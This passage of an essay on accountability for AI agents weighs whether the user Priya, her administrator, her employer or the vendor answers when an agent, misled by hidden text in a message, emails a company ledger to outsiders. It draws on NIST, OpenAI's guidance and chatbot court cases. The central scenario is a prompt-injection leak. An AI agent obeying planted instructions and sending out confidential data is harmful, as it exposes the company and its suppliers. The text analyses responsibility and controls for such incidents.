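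NIST's later post, *Back to the Future*, recommends giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. It warns that running commands with a user's authorization undermines non-repudiation, since the agent may do things the user didn't understand or agree to. The project page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists a summary of public comments but no finished guidance. Even if NIST settles how to record both the agent's identity and the operator's, companies and courts will still have to decide who answers for what the agent does.

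### The user, the administrator, the employer and the vendor

The agent can't answer for the leaked ledger because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, it has no legal personhood. Nobody can sue it or make it pay the suppliers. In their April 2026 survey, they found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, so courts and companies have to apply older ideas about responsibility to the people and organisations around the agent.

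#### Priya

Priya chose to hand over the task, and she knows best what she wanted from it. If she bore no responsibility, she could give an agent a reckless instruction and blame the software. Holding her responsible would give her a reason to word requests carefully, check important results and stop an agent that behaves strangely. It would also ensure every task has a named person who can explain its purpose.

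But she couldn't see the hidden text, and she didn't choose the model or configure its mail permissions. An agent can send the ledger before she has time to read a warning. If the company punishes her anyway, her colleagues may avoid useful agents or hide mistakes, and the permission that allowed the leak will remain.

It seems fair to hold the user responsible for what she asked for, what she knowingly approved and any warning she ignored, but not for every action her credential allowed.

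#### The administrator

The administrator could have limited the agent's mail to company addresses. That one setting could protect 1,000 employees, who would otherwise each have to notice every suspicious message. This is a strong reason to hold administrators responsible for foreseeable gaps. Enterprise Security Tech quotes a commentator, Surace, who wants every agent to have a human owner, and someone to approve what it can do, which systems it can access and what risks it may take.

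But the administrator doesn't know what each employee will ask the agent to do, and may have allowed outside addresses because the sales team needed them. An administrator who takes all the blame for leaks and gets no credit for useful work will tend to block too much. It would also be unfair to blame administrators for a broad permission if their managers had rejected a narrower one.

#### The employer

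Priya's employer benefits from the agent's work, chooses the vendor and decides how much to spend on controls. It can also compensate the suppliers, which Priya probably can't. OpenAI's guide accordingly leaves responsibility for the outcome with the person or organisation that deployed the agent.

A Canadian case supports this for claims by outsiders. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but in February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible for the information on its website. Okta, which describes the case, stresses that the airline had no record linking the chatbot's answers to a responsible person. But the airline's responsibility to the passenger didn't depend on which employee had configured the chatbot. Such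 a record would matter more inside the company, where someone has to fix the problem.

A company can also make a senior person answer for an action that the log attributes to someone else. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires executives of US-listed companies to personally certify financial controls. If Priya's agent posts false entries because those controls are poor, the executives may have to explain their certification, even though the ledger's log doesn't name them.

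The main objection to blaming only the employer is that no particular person may then feel obliged to act. OpenAI advises companies to list an accountable owner for every agent. That person needs the authority to change the agent's permissions or shut it down, since otherwise they would be blamed for an agent they can't control.

#### The vendor

The vendor may be the only party that can make the model harder to mislead, and one improvement could help thousands of customers. If the vendor promised to block outside recipients and the control failed, it should answer for that failure. Some courts are open to claims against AI developers. According to Okta, a federal court in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed in May 2025, though that ruling didn't establish liability.

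On the other hand, vendors can't yet prevent every prompt injection, and they don't know which of their customers' recipients are legitimate. If they had to pay for every misuse of permissions their customers chose, they might offer only very limited agents.

OpenAI's guide divides the work between vendor and customer when the vendor runs the agent's platform and harness. The vendor secures the service and protects any credentials it stores. The customer decides who may use the agent, what data it can reach and when it needs approval. OpenAI has an interest in this division because it sells such platforms, but the division fairly closely matches what each side can control. It works less well if the vendor's default settings are unsafe or its instructions are unclear, because the customer may not have understood what it was choosing.

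The suppliers should be able to hold Priya's company responsible for the leaked ledger without first working out which employee or product failed. The company can then ask why the agent could email outsiders and whether the vendor's controls worked as promised. If Priya sent a clear request and never saw the outside address, she should have to explain what she asked for, but not take the blame for the email.
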